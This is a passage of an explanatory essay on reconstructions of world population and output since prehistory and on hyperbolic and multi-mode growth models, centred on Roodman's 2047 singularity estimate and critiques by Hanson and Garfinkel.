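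Maddison estimated output for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and more often after that. For some periods he assumed the growth of income rather than measuring it. The version De Long used assumes that from 1500 to 1820 income per person was constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and grew by 0.2% a year in Western Europe. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* uses Maddison's figures for antiquity to rank Roman Italy between today's Madagascar and Malawi. But the Roman state did not collect national accounts, and even modern accounts can be revised substantially. Book and Sword points out that a change of method raised Nigeria's measured output by 89% in a year.

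De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, extended the record by a million years. From the early 19th century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per person was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and used it to infer income from population growth. His results imply an income of about $340 per person when population is constant and about $457 when it grows by 0.1% a year.

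Roodman objects that De Long fitted the line to a period when the world was leaving the Malthusian regime, then applied it to a period inside that regime. Its results also poorly matched the estimates Maddison later published. De Long has income per person rising from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in the year 1000, while Maddison has it falling from $467 to $453.

De Long then made a second adjustment, for new kinds of goods. Standard figures value old and new output at the same prices, so they leave out the gain from inventing goods that earlier people could not buy at any price. He estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. Taking this to mean that the range of goods had quadrupled, he multiplied income growth since 1800 by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. His preferred series grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000, compared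 with 59-fold without the adjustment. Roodman rejected the adjustment because the variety of goods also increased before 1800. Adjusting only the last two centuries makes the final rise look steeper relative to earlier growth.

In his own series, Roodman sets income at $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. He uses Maddison's estimates, with some revisions for Western Europe, for the years 1, 1000, and 1500 onward. Between those dates, he assumes that the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population.

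| Year | Population, Roodman (millions) | Output, Roodman | Output, De Long without new goods | Output, De Long's preferred series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 168 | 78 | 69 | 19 |
| 1000 | 265 | 120 | 131 | 35 |
| 1500 | 438 | 274 | 218 | 59 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 5,318 | 5,379 | 4,082 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 36,806 | 38,282 | 41,017 |

Output is in billions of 1990 dollars. Maddison's own total for the year 1 is $103 billion, higher than any of these, because he preferred a larger estimate of Asia's population.

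The two methods give opposite directions of change in world income per person around the Black Death, when European incomes probably rose. In De Long's series without new goods, it rises by 44% between 1300 and 1400. In Roodman's, it falls from $551 to $541 because his interpolation lowers income whenever population falls in that period, a problem he recognised.

Skeletons provide a separate check on past income levels. In a reprint of his paper for Equitable Growth (2014), De Long admitted that inferring near-subsistence incomes from slow population growth means making data up "out of thin air", and cited studies of height in support. Men in pre-industrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches (160 cm), compared with 69 inches (175 cm) today, and their bones and teeth show malnutrition and disease. Heights had no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the industrial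 age. This evidence supports lasting poverty but is too imprecise to distinguish an income of $467 from one of $453. It also casts doubt on the $400 baseline, since people just before agriculture were about as tall as people today and may have been better fed than later farmers.

Modern figures continue to improve, but the early estimates have changed little. The series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, last updated in July 2026, still combines modern statistics with the Maddison Project's 2023 release and Maddison's 2010 database.

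### Fitting output means fitting population again

Only three of the 22 dates in Roodman's series between 10,000 BCE and 1500 have an income estimate from Maddison. Of the other 19 incomes, one is the $400 assumption and 18 are interpolated. Over the period, population grows about 110-fold, while income per person grows less than 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for 91% of the growth in output.

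The interpolation makes the dependence exact. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population rises from 4 million to 168 million and income from $400 to $467. If the logarithm of income rises in proportion to the logarithm of population, N, then income is proportional to N^0.04, because

ln(467/400) / ln(168/4) ≈ 0.04

Output, Y, is population times income, so it is proportional to N^1.04. If population grows hyperbolically, with a growth rate proportional to N^B, then output's growth rate is 1.04 times as large and proportional to Y^(B/1.04). Output is therefore hyperbolic too, with almost the same scale effect. For these ten thousand years, an output fit can't confirm a population fit, since the only real difference between the two series is a small assumed rise in income.

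The same is true of De Long's figures before 1820, for which he calculated income from population growth. Some output estimates are also circular in a less direct way, because McEvedy and Jones sometimes judged a population from the economy they imagined, and later authors multiplied that population by an assumed income to estimate the economy.

### Which conclusions survive

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues put the uncertainty of HYDE's population figures at ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% from 2000 onward. They do not say how likely the true value is to lie within these ranges. For 10,000 BCE, their central estimate is 4.4 million people, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million.

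Such errors matter most for estimates of slow, early growth. If a starting figure is wrong by a factor of k, the average growth rate over the next T years is wrong by ln(k)/T. A threefold error spread over 1,500 years changes the rate by 0.07 percentage points a year. That is negligible beside the 20th century's growth of about 1.4% a year, but as large as the estimated rate of 0.06% a year between the years 1 and 1500.

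The table applies HYDE's ranges to Roodman's population figures, using HYDE's own limits for 10,000 BCE. The extremes combine the largest errors at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Central growth rate per year | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| 1 to 1700 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.17% |
| 1700 to 1900 | 0.48% | 0.34% | 0.64% |
| 1900 to 2000 | 1.36% | 1.30% | 1.42% |

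No combination of these errors could remove the acceleration since 1700, because the ranges for the last three periods don't overlap. Growth also became faster after the invention of farming. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and even if the species had started with two people and reached HYDE's upper limit of 8.9 million by 10,000 BCE, its growth would have averaged only about 0.005% a year, well below the lowest rate in the table.

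The record is much less informative between those two changes. The first two rows overlap, so the figures can't show that growth was faster after the year 1 than before it. Changing a single estimate can also reverse which of two periods appears to have grown faster. Kremer's series has 5 million people in 5000 BCE, but De Long notes that Kenneth Blaxter's 1986 estimate for that date, roughly 40 million, is about eight times as large as anyone else's.

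| Period | Growth per year with 5 million in 5000 BCE | Growth per year with 40 million in 5000 BCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 0.004% | 0.046% |
| 5000 BCE to 1 | 0.071% | 0.029% |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.061% | 0.061% |

The usual figure implies that growth jumped after 5000 BCE and then slowed slightly, whereas Blaxter's implies that it slowed first and sped up later. Blaxter is an outlier, but not the only author to depart from the consensus. A note in BestRef's *Segundo milénio a.C. (Portuguese Wikipedia)* cites Biraben for a population of about 80 million in 2000 BCE, about three times the 27 million in Roodman's series.

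The shape of growth between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE is therefore largely unknown, and so is the scale effect B for that period. Roodman used HYDE's ranges to give the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. This reduces their influence but can't correct an error that all the sources share. Standard errors from such fits measure the scatter of the published figures around a curve, and the compilers had already smoothed away some of that scatter.

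## What does Roodman's stochastic fit of world output find?

The 2047 date comes from a June 2020 paper by David Roodman, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so catalogues may date it to that year, but its data end in 2019.

Roodman wanted what Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called an outside view. The two psychologists found that forecasts improve when people check the details of a case against the record of similar cases. The details suggest that world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, since population growth is slowing and poor countries can catch up with rich ones only once. For the outside view, Roodman asked how the growth rate changed as the economy became larger. There is only one world economy, so his record is a single history.

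### How one shock changes later growth

Most earlier authors fitted the solution of the hyperbolic equation to the data and treated each gap between the curve and an estimate as an isolated error. If a plague put population below the curve in one century, the prediction for the next century did not change. But when growth depends on size, a plague also slows later growth.

In the earlier example, a population of 1 billion reaches infinity after 100 years. Suppose a shock at the start removes or adds 10% of the population.

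| Starting population (billions) | After 50 years | After 90 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.7 | Year 111 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | Year 100 |
| 1.1 | 2.4 | 110 | Year 91 |

After 90 years, the bad shock has halved the population and the good one has multiplied it by eleven. The distribution of possible outcomes therefore has a long upper tail, and a method that assumes symmetrical errors of a fixed size will misestimate how surprising an observation is.

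Kremer's regressions avoid part of this problem because they predict growth in each interval from the actual population at its start. But Roodman objects that Kremer applied one growth rule to intervals ranging from about a decade to hundreds of thousands of years. If a rule with a random error holds for five-year steps, the same rule doesn't hold for ten-year steps. Growth over ten years comes from applying the rule twice, and the error in the first step changes the starting point for the second.

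### The equation

A rule that works for intervals of any length has to describe infinitely short ones and build up from there. The mathematician Kiyosi Itô worked out how to do this with random shocks in the mid-20th century, and economists later used his stochastic calculus to price stock options. Roodman applied it to GWP, written Y and measured in billions of 1990 dollars:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

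This is a diffusion model, in which a quantity moves by a steady tendency plus continuous random shocks. The first term in the brackets is the hyperbolic equation. The second adds a constant growth rate, δ, which is negative if tools wear out and people forget skills faster than anything outside the model replaces them. The last term adds the shocks, where σ sets their size and W is a random walk whose variance grows by 1 each year.

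Running the equation many times from the same initial output gives many alternative histories, which might differ, for example, in when or whether someone invents the wheel. Together, these histories give a probability distribution for output at each date.

Roodman chose the square root because it makes the equation solvable, and warned that it might misstate how random history has been. For recent decades, it greatly overstates the randomness. Dividing the last term by Y shows that one year's shocks to the growth rate have a standard deviation of σ·Y^(B/2). With his preferred estimates, this is about 0.5 percentage points in 10,000 BCE and 10 percentage points in 2019. In his data, annual growth since 1950 has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points and has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%.

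### Turning output into a process from finance

The substitution X = Y^(−B), which turned the deterministic equation into a straight-line fall to zero, also simplifies the random version. It becomes

dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

with

a = σ²B²/2

b = −Bδ

c = −Bs + σ²B(B + 1)/2

The first part of c is the steady fall in X given by the deterministic equation. The second part appears because X is a curved function of Y, so equal upward and downward shocks to Y raise X on average. With the preferred estimates, the second part slows the annual fall in X from about 0.000081 to 0.000072.

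The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross made it a standard model in finance in 1985. Its great advantage is an exact formula for the probability of every value at any later date, given X today. Most equations of this kind require simulation.

The formula also needs a rule for what happens when X reaches zero and output becomes infinite. A "reflecting" boundary returns output immediately to finite values, and an "absorbing" one leaves it infinite for ever. Roodman tried both, and the absorbing version fitted every series better. The fits can differ even though nobody has observed infinite output, because reflection is possible only if X tends to rise when it is close to zero, and in the historical record X has fallen towards zero.

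### Choosing the constants

Roodman estimated s, B, δ and σ by maximum likelihood, which selects the constants that make the observed history most probable. The likelihood is calculated one observation at a time. For example, output in the year 1000 was about $120 billion, and from that starting point the model gives a probability density for every possible output in 1100. The density at the recorded figure for 1100, $164 billion, is one factor in the likelihood. The next factor comes from predicting output in 1200 from that $164 billion. The product of all these densities is the likelihood of the whole series.

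An unexpected value in 1100 therefore changes the forecast for 1200. The method can also handle the data's uneven spacing, with the first two observations 5,000 years apart and the last two nine years apart.

To compare this method with Kremer's, Roodman simulated histories with a known scale effect. He set B to 0.552, started each history at $1.6 billion, as in 10,000 BCE, and advanced it in steps of a tenth of a year until it reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. He discarded histories that ended lower than they began. He sampled the rest at the same relative spacing as the real series and applied both methods to the samples.

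| Method | Average error in B | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood with the diffusion model | −0.0008 | 0.05 |
| Kremer's nonlinear least squares | +0.019 | 0.136 |

The average estimate from Kremer's method was within 0.02 of the true value, but the estimates were almost three times as scattered as Roodman's. Roodman acknowledged that theory guaranteed his method's success, because his own model had generated the histories. The exercise measures how much precision the method adds if the model is correct, but it can't show whether the model is correct.

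### Four samples, four dates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series, two starting in 1,000,000 BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. For each starting date, one version uses annual data after 1950 and the other keeps about one observation a decade. The median singularity date is the year by which half of the simulated paths starting from actual 2019 output have become infinite.

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | Observations | B (standard error) | Median singularity date (standard error, years) |
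|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) |
| 1,000,000 BCE | One per decade | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BCE | One per decade | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) |

Roodman "mildly" preferred the last row. The very early figures are mostly guesswork, and he doubted that the same constants could apply before and after people developed language, which he dated to 40,000–50,000 years ago. Language let an idea spread without waiting for the inventor's descendants to multiply.

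Roodman drops the annual data because modern economies have booms and recessions. After a good year output tends to fall back towards its trend, and after a bad year it tends to recover. The diffusion model doesn't include this return to trend, so when it is fitted to annual data, these short cycles may look like evidence that higher output leads to slower growth, which would lower the estimate of B.

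The explanation is reasonable, but if the model were right, extra observations would make the estimates more precise without systematically moving them much. Switching between annual and ten-yearly data instead moves the date by 19 years in one pair of samples and 26 in the other, about two or three times the standard error of the preferred date. The date is therefore more uncertain than its standard error suggests, because it also depends on how often the modern economy is sampled.

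The preferred date of 2047 follows almost directly from X. In 2019, output was $73,640 billion, which makes X about 0.0021. X falls by an average of 0.000072 a year, so it reaches zero after about 28 years. The shocks spread the paths around that date, and Roodman's formula implies that output becomes infinite between about 2039 and 2059 on 90% of them. This range reflects only the shocks, with the model's constants fixed at their estimated values. The standard error of eight years measures uncertainty about the constants and gives a separate 95% range of about 16 years either side of 2047.

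Roodman also tested whether one constant average growth rate could explain the record. He set s to zero, which removes the accelerating term, and decisively rejected the resulting model in all four samples. This rules out a single exponential over the whole period, but the test did not cover a series of different exponentials.

The million-year samples raise a separate problem. Under the estimates in the first row of the table, an economy starting from 1,000,000 BCE has a 97.8% chance of never taking off. In a set of 99 simulated histories, output exploded in one and never escaped decline in the others. Roodman offers two explanations. The model may be roughly right and humanity lucky, in which case only the lucky histories have people who can write about them. Or the model may be seriously incomplete, which he says it surely is. Its single equation for output can't represent the Malthusian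 balance between population and income, which held the real economy nearly steady for so long.

### Population and income on their own

Roodman also applied the model to other series, again from 10,000 BCE with one observation a decade after 1950.

| Series | B (standard error) | Median singularity date (standard error, years) |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) |
| World population | 0.558 (0.068) | 2175 (48) |
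| World income per person | 1.699 (0.335) | 2028 (5) |
| Income per person in France | 0.945 (0.262) | 2065 (43) |

Population and output have almost the same scale effect, as expected, since population accounts for most of the growth in output before 1500. The predicted dates differ by 128 years because population growth has slowed sharply since the 1960s. Roodman's B for population is about half of Kremer's 1.03. He doesn't say why, but his data include almost thirty more years of slowing growth, and Kremer's estimates also fell when Kremer added later observations.

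France stands in for the technological frontier, since it was fairly rich in both Roman and modern times and has unusually long records. Neither income series suits the model. The equation assumes that a quantity helps to produce more of itself, which is true of output, because people can invest it, but not of income per person. The fits are also poor. Starting from 10,000 BCE, half of the simulated paths for both income series become infinite before 6600 BCE. The date of 2028 for world income per person therefore deserves little weight, despite its small standard error.

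### A chance of one in 10^69

Even with randomness included, Roodman's preferred fit makes it almost certain that output eventually becomes infinite. Starting from the 2019 level, the chance that it never does is about 10^(−69). Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not certain.

The size of the number comes from the only escape route in the equation. When δ is negative, there is a level of output at which depreciation exactly offsets growth:

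s·Y^B = −δ

Below that level an economy tends to shrink, and above it an economy tends to grow. The preferred estimates put the threshold at $69 million, which would support about 170,000 people at $400 each. Output in 2019 was about a million times higher. In the model, growth is expected to carry output to infinity within a few decades. Output would avoid this singularity for ever only if random shocks first pushed it down towards the threshold.

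The exponent of −69 is not meaningful because it depends on δ, which Roodman estimates at −0.003% a year with a standard error almost four times as large. If δ were zero or positive, there would be no threshold and the chance of escape would be zero. The other three samples give chances of about 10^(−44), 10^(−139) and 10^(−154). The size varies widely, but the chance is negligible in every sample if the equation is true.

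More important, the calculation leaves out the possibility that the equation is false. It assumes that the scale effect never changes and that resources never run short. It also rules out sudden catastrophes, because paths in a diffusion model are continuous. Roodman regards infinite output as physically impossible. Someone who is 99% sure that the model will keep working, and who thinks output will stay finite if it doesn't, must still put the chance of no explosion at about 1%, which is about 10^67 times Roodman's figure.

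A smaller discrepancy is in the chance of no explosion starting from 10,000 BCE. Roodman's plain-language account gives 1 in 100 million, but the technical paper gives 1.6 × 10^(−10), or about 1 in 6 billion. The 1 in 100 million figure matches the standard error instead.

### Do errors in the ancient data matter?

Roodman tested how far the result depends on the early figures by using the HYDE database's uncertainty ranges for population. He scaled every output figure down by its uncertainty, which cuts the figure for 10,000 BCE by about 63% and leaves modern figures almost unchanged. This lowered B to 0.492 and moved the predicted date to 2050. Scaling the figures up instead, which multiplies the earliest by 2.7, raised B to 0.616 and moved the date to 2043.

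The date is therefore not very sensitive to a consistent error in one direction across the whole ancient record. But the test moves neighbouring figures together, so the series stays smooth. It doesn't show what would happen if the historians' smooth curve between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE leaves out long booms and declines. Including them could change both B and the estimated size of the shocks.

Changing the source of the income figures made more difference. With both series ending in 2000, the scale effect was 0.517 using De Long's output estimates and 0.595 using Roodman's. De Long's estimates also gave a singularity date nine years earlier. The two series share most of their population figures, so this isn't a test with independent data either.

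### Where the model is surprised

The model gives a probability distribution for each observation, so one can check how often it is wrong. For example, if actual output in 1870 is higher than 80% of the outcomes the model predicts from output in 1820, that observation is at the 80th percentile. If the model is correct, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each should be unrelated to the one before.

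| Start of data | Data after 1950 | Evenly spread? (p-value) | Unrelated to one another? (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | Annual | No (below 0.001) | No (below 0.001) |
| 1,000,000 BCE | One per decade | Not rejected (0.488) | No (0.003) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | No (0.005) | No (below 0.001) |
| 10,000 BCE | One per decade | Not rejected (0.489) | No (0.007) |

The p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the model were correct. Both series with annual data fail both tests. The ten-yearly series pass the first test but fail the second. Roodman cautions that they may pass the first only because they have too few observations to reveal a problem.

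The square-root term probably explains part of the first failure. In the two annual fits, the modelled shocks to yearly growth have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points in 1950 and 5 or 6 by 2019, compared with about 1.5 in the data. Actual growth has been much steadier than in the model, so the percentiles should bunch together instead of spreading evenly.

The second failure is easier to interpret historically. In a stricter version of the check, Roodman predicted each observation after fitting the model only to earlier data. For 1820, he fitted it to the record up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of those paths. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them included the earlier acceleration.

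One observation at the 95th percentile is weak evidence against the model. In a draft abstract, Roodman gives the 19th-century surge a two-tailed p-value of about 0.1, meaning that if the model were right, a surprise that large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. The run of three successive observations above the 90th percentile is stronger evidence, because the model gives about a 1% chance of such a run anywhere among the 14 observations from 1600 to 2019.

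Since 1960 the errors have gone the other way, with every observation lower than the model predicts. In the fit to the full series, each is at a lower percentile than the one before. Output has kept growing, but its growth has not accelerated as the equation requires. This failure matters more than an equally large one in the Middle Ages would, because a hyperbolic model's predictions are most distinctive near the singularity, and these are the closest years in the record to the predicted date.

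In his abstract, Roodman emphasises a more favourable comparison. When he ran 10,000 simulations from 10,000 BCE, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. But he had fitted the model's constants to that same history, and the simulated paths differ enormously. In one set of 20, the earliest explosion came before 3000 BCE, while some paths had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date for these simulations was 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. The step-by-step percentiles are the better test, because it is hard for any one history to contradict a model that allows so many.

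### Why steady growth has to be assumed

Roodman answers the charge of mere curve-fitting by arguing that the hyperbolic equation is a special case of a standard theory. In the economist Robert Solow's 1956 model, the economy combines labour, machines and technology, and people invest part of the output in more machines. Extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains, so investment alone can't sustain growth. Output settles into steady growth because Solow assumed, without explaining why, that labour and technology grow at constant rates.

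Roodman's plain-language account gives a simple example of an economy that also invests output in improving technology. The economy starts with one unit of technology and one of every other input, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input, including technology, grows by the amount of output. Doubling the other inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. The table extends his example by one generation and adds a case in which technology never changes.

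| Generation | Each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

With fixed technology, output grows exponentially, doubling every generation, but with improving technology it grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49 over successive generations.

The technical version has five inputs:

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

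Here A is technology, K is capital, P is population, H is human capital (education and skills) and R is natural resources, which stay fixed at first. Each of the other four gains from investment and loses from depreciation:

d(input)/dt = (share of output invested)·A^φ·Y + δ·(input)

The exponent φ can differ between inputs. It describes whether better technology makes investment in that input more or less productive.

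When every input depends on output in this way, steady growth almost never occurs, and under most plausible values the economy either shrinks towards nothing or becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman illustrates this with two simulated economies that each start with one unit of population. In the first, the other three inputs start at 0.03117, and the economy explodes around 1800 after millennia of near stagnation. In the second, they start at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, and the economy stays poor. Roodman chose the first value to produce a realistic date, so the timing is not evidence for the theory. The example shows that an explosion can follow a long period of apparent stability, and that a small difference in starting inputs can determine whether it happens.

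The theory also gives a reason for modeling output alone with a single equation. As the full system approaches a singularity, all the inputs that grow become infinite at the same date, like technology and capital in Johansen and Sornette's model. Each then approximately follows its own hyperbolic equation, in which depreciation hardly matters. But the approximation improves only as the singularity gets closer, so the theory gives little support for applying a single equation to thousands of years of near stagnation.

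### When ideas become harder to find

One might expect explosive growth to end if each new advance costs more than the last. In Roodman's model the exponent φ for technology itself, φ_A, measures this. At φ_A = 0, a given amount of research spending always adds the same amount to technology, and a negative value means that it adds less as technology improves. (The φ in Kremer's equations corresponds to 1 + φ_A.)

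From the scale effect for output, Roodman derived an approximate value:

φ_A ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

With B = 0.552, this gives 0.20 (standard error 0.18). He concluded that returns to research have been roughly constant over the very long run. But he calculated a much less favourable φ_A of about −3 from more recent evidence, using US figures for 1930 to 2015 from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

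Even −3 does not prevent an explosion in his model. With the exponents above, the condition for one is

0.9 + 0.1·φ_A > 0

so φ_A only has to be above −9. As in Kremer's model, growth can provide enough extra research to make up for the difficulty.

This conclusion depends heavily on how the model treats population. In the equations, more output always supports more people. Roodman allows for falling birth rates by letting better technology weaken this effect. He sets the exponent for this at −0.1, a size he calls arbitrary. At that value, a tenfold improvement in technology reduces the number of people added per unit of output by only about a fifth. In reality, population growth has slowed while output has continued to rise.

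If population doesn't respond to output, Roodman's more general condition for an explosion requires φ_A to be above about −1.6. The long-run estimate of 0.20 meets that condition, but the modern American estimate of −3 does not. With the modern estimate, the theory therefore predicts an explosion if population grows in response to output, but not otherwise.

The main rival explanation, proposed by the economist Charles Jones, is that a growing population provides the extra researchers needed to keep growth steady. One advantage of this explanation is that populations have a natural biological tendency to grow exponentially. Roodman objected that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew at a steady 1.7%. This is a reasonable objection, but a rising share of people in research and longer education could have made up for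 slower population growth for a while. Steady modern growth remains a puzzle for both theories, especially the one that predicts acceleration.

### From explosion to collapse

The simulated economies so far treat natural resources as a fixed stock that production never uses up. At the end of the paper, Roodman let the stock grow by 0.1% a year, because sunlight renews it, and had production deplete it by an amount equal to 1% of output. He kept everything else the same as in the simulated economy that explodes around 1800.

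For a long time, resources accumulate faster than the small economy can use them, which brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Output then rises so fast that depletion far exceeds renewal, the stock of resources plunges, and output falls to zero with it. Until output starts to fall, its path looks much like the one that leads to infinity.

Roodman's simulation shows that, in theory, growth can accelerate as it has in history without ever becoming infinite. The impossibility of infinite output is therefore no reason to reject every model of accelerating growth. Roodman doesn't offer the simulation as a forecast. The rates of renewal and depletion are illustrative, and the simulated people keep investing and depleting at the same rates while their economy collapses. Real people might switch to other sources of energy or protect what is left.

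### Instability instead of infinity

Delays in feedback would also remove the infinity, as Ord later argued. Roodman accepts this but notes that output could still become enormous. He considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause of another great acceleration.

Roodman's main conclusion is that a system whose growth rate rises with its size has no natural resting point, and small differences can send it towards a boom or a collapse. In his plain-language account, he writes that world output "might someday spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". He takes the singularity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and a reason to doubt that it will keep growing at the steady rates of the past two centuries.

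The evidence for this reading is mixed. The record shows that growth can change greatly, and the surge of the 19th century exceeded even the predictions of a model in which growth accelerates. Since 1960, however, the economy has been more stable than the model predicts. The fit also doesn't measure the risk of collapse. Only random shocks and depreciation can lower output in it, and the estimated depreciation rate of 0.003% a year is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The warning about collapse comes from the multi-factor theory and its illustrative numbers, not from the fit to history that produced the date of 2047.

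## Does the record show one hyperbola or several growth regimes?

Roodman's fit rules out one constant average growth rate for all of history, but he did not test a series of rates, each faster than the last. Many historians describe such a series, in which hunter-gatherers multiplied very slowly, farmers faster and industrial societies much faster, with roughly steady growth within each era. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats the rapid growth of the last 200 years as undisputed. The open question is whether that growth came from continuous acceleration or from a new "growth mode".

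### Output as a sum of exponentials

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned the eras into an equation. His revision of May 2000 uses 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, most of them from De Long's preferred series. The simplest model adds several exponentials together:

Y = Y₁·e^(g₁t) + Y₂·e^(g₂t) + Y₃·e^(g₃t) + …

Each term grows at its own constant rate. A fast-growing term makes no visible difference while it is small, but once it overtakes the others it sets the growth rate of the total.

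With four exponential terms, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The exponential model fits better partly because it has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three.

One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era and seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried joining neighbouring terms, x and y, with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

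(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the change from one mode to the next more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Three exponentials joined this way also have eight constants, and their average error was 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
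| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The estimated a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. At a = 0.094, the growth rate takes about 430 years, centred on 2020, to go from 10% to 90% of the way between the old rate and the new industrial one.

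Both ends of this fit have problems. Hanson had only two population figures from before 10,000 BCE, and one of them, Weiss's half a million, is probably an error. Weiss's own inputs imply 9.65 million, which is more than the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE and would leave no steady hunting mode.

De Long's preferred series includes his allowance for new goods, which accounts for some of the industrial jump in the data. The CES fit implies that growth rose from 5.0% a year in 2000 to 5.5% in 2020, but output in Roodman's series grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Adding De Long's allowance, which averages about 0.7 percentage points a year, raises that to about 4.4%, still below the prediction.

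### Projecting the next mode

Hanson then asked what a further mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In the CES fit, farming grew about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. For a third ratio, he compared hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains before humans appeared. Their size doubled roughly every 34 million years, and hunting grew about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three ratios gives a doubling time for the next mode of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

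Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the agreement comes from three ratios, and one of them compares brain size with economic output. Only two transitions took place within the human economy. The result also depends on whether the 58-year term counts as a mode of its own. If it does, as in the simple sum, the industrial revolution becomes two smaller jumps, and the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years.

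The date of the next mode is even less certain. If each mode multiplies world output by about as much as the farming or hunting mode did, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Measuring the growth of each mode's own term instead gives 2067 or 2075. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

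When fitted only to data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the 37-fold growth in Hanson's series. The CES version, which Hanson preferred, predicted 22-fold growth.

### Did growth accelerate before industry?

The two descriptions disagree most about the long farming era. If growth was hyperbolic, it should have sped up throughout that era, but Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that it did.

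He began with the same kind of regression as Kremer's, in which population grows at a rate proportional to N^B. Starting with population estimates from 10,000 BCE, he added later ones one at a time and re-estimated the scale effect, B, at each step. B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with steady exponential growth (B = 0) but not with Kremer's value of 1.

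Giving longer intervals more weight made B significantly positive for most of the record. But that result came mainly from the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which covers the start of farming. When Garfinkel removed it, B was not significantly positive until around the industrial revolution.

He argues that Kremer's result is stronger because any lasting rise in growth produces a positive B. If population had stood still until 1700 and grown by 2% a year from then on, the regression would find a scale effect even though size had no influence on growth, because growth would be faster at all the larger population sizes. Kremer's full sample includes the industrial revolution, so it can't distinguish a real scale effect from a lasting rise in growth that had some other cause.

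In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that rejecting B = 1 does not rule out a singularity, because any B above zero leads to one. An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 includes many such values, although Roodman's own estimate for output, 0.55, lies just outside it. Roodman also pointed out that Garfinkel had no explicit model of how random shocks affect later growth. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms but said he would not trust a result from such poor data if it depended on the choice of error model.

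Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration by comparing growth over a longer period. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have been slower before the year 1 than after.

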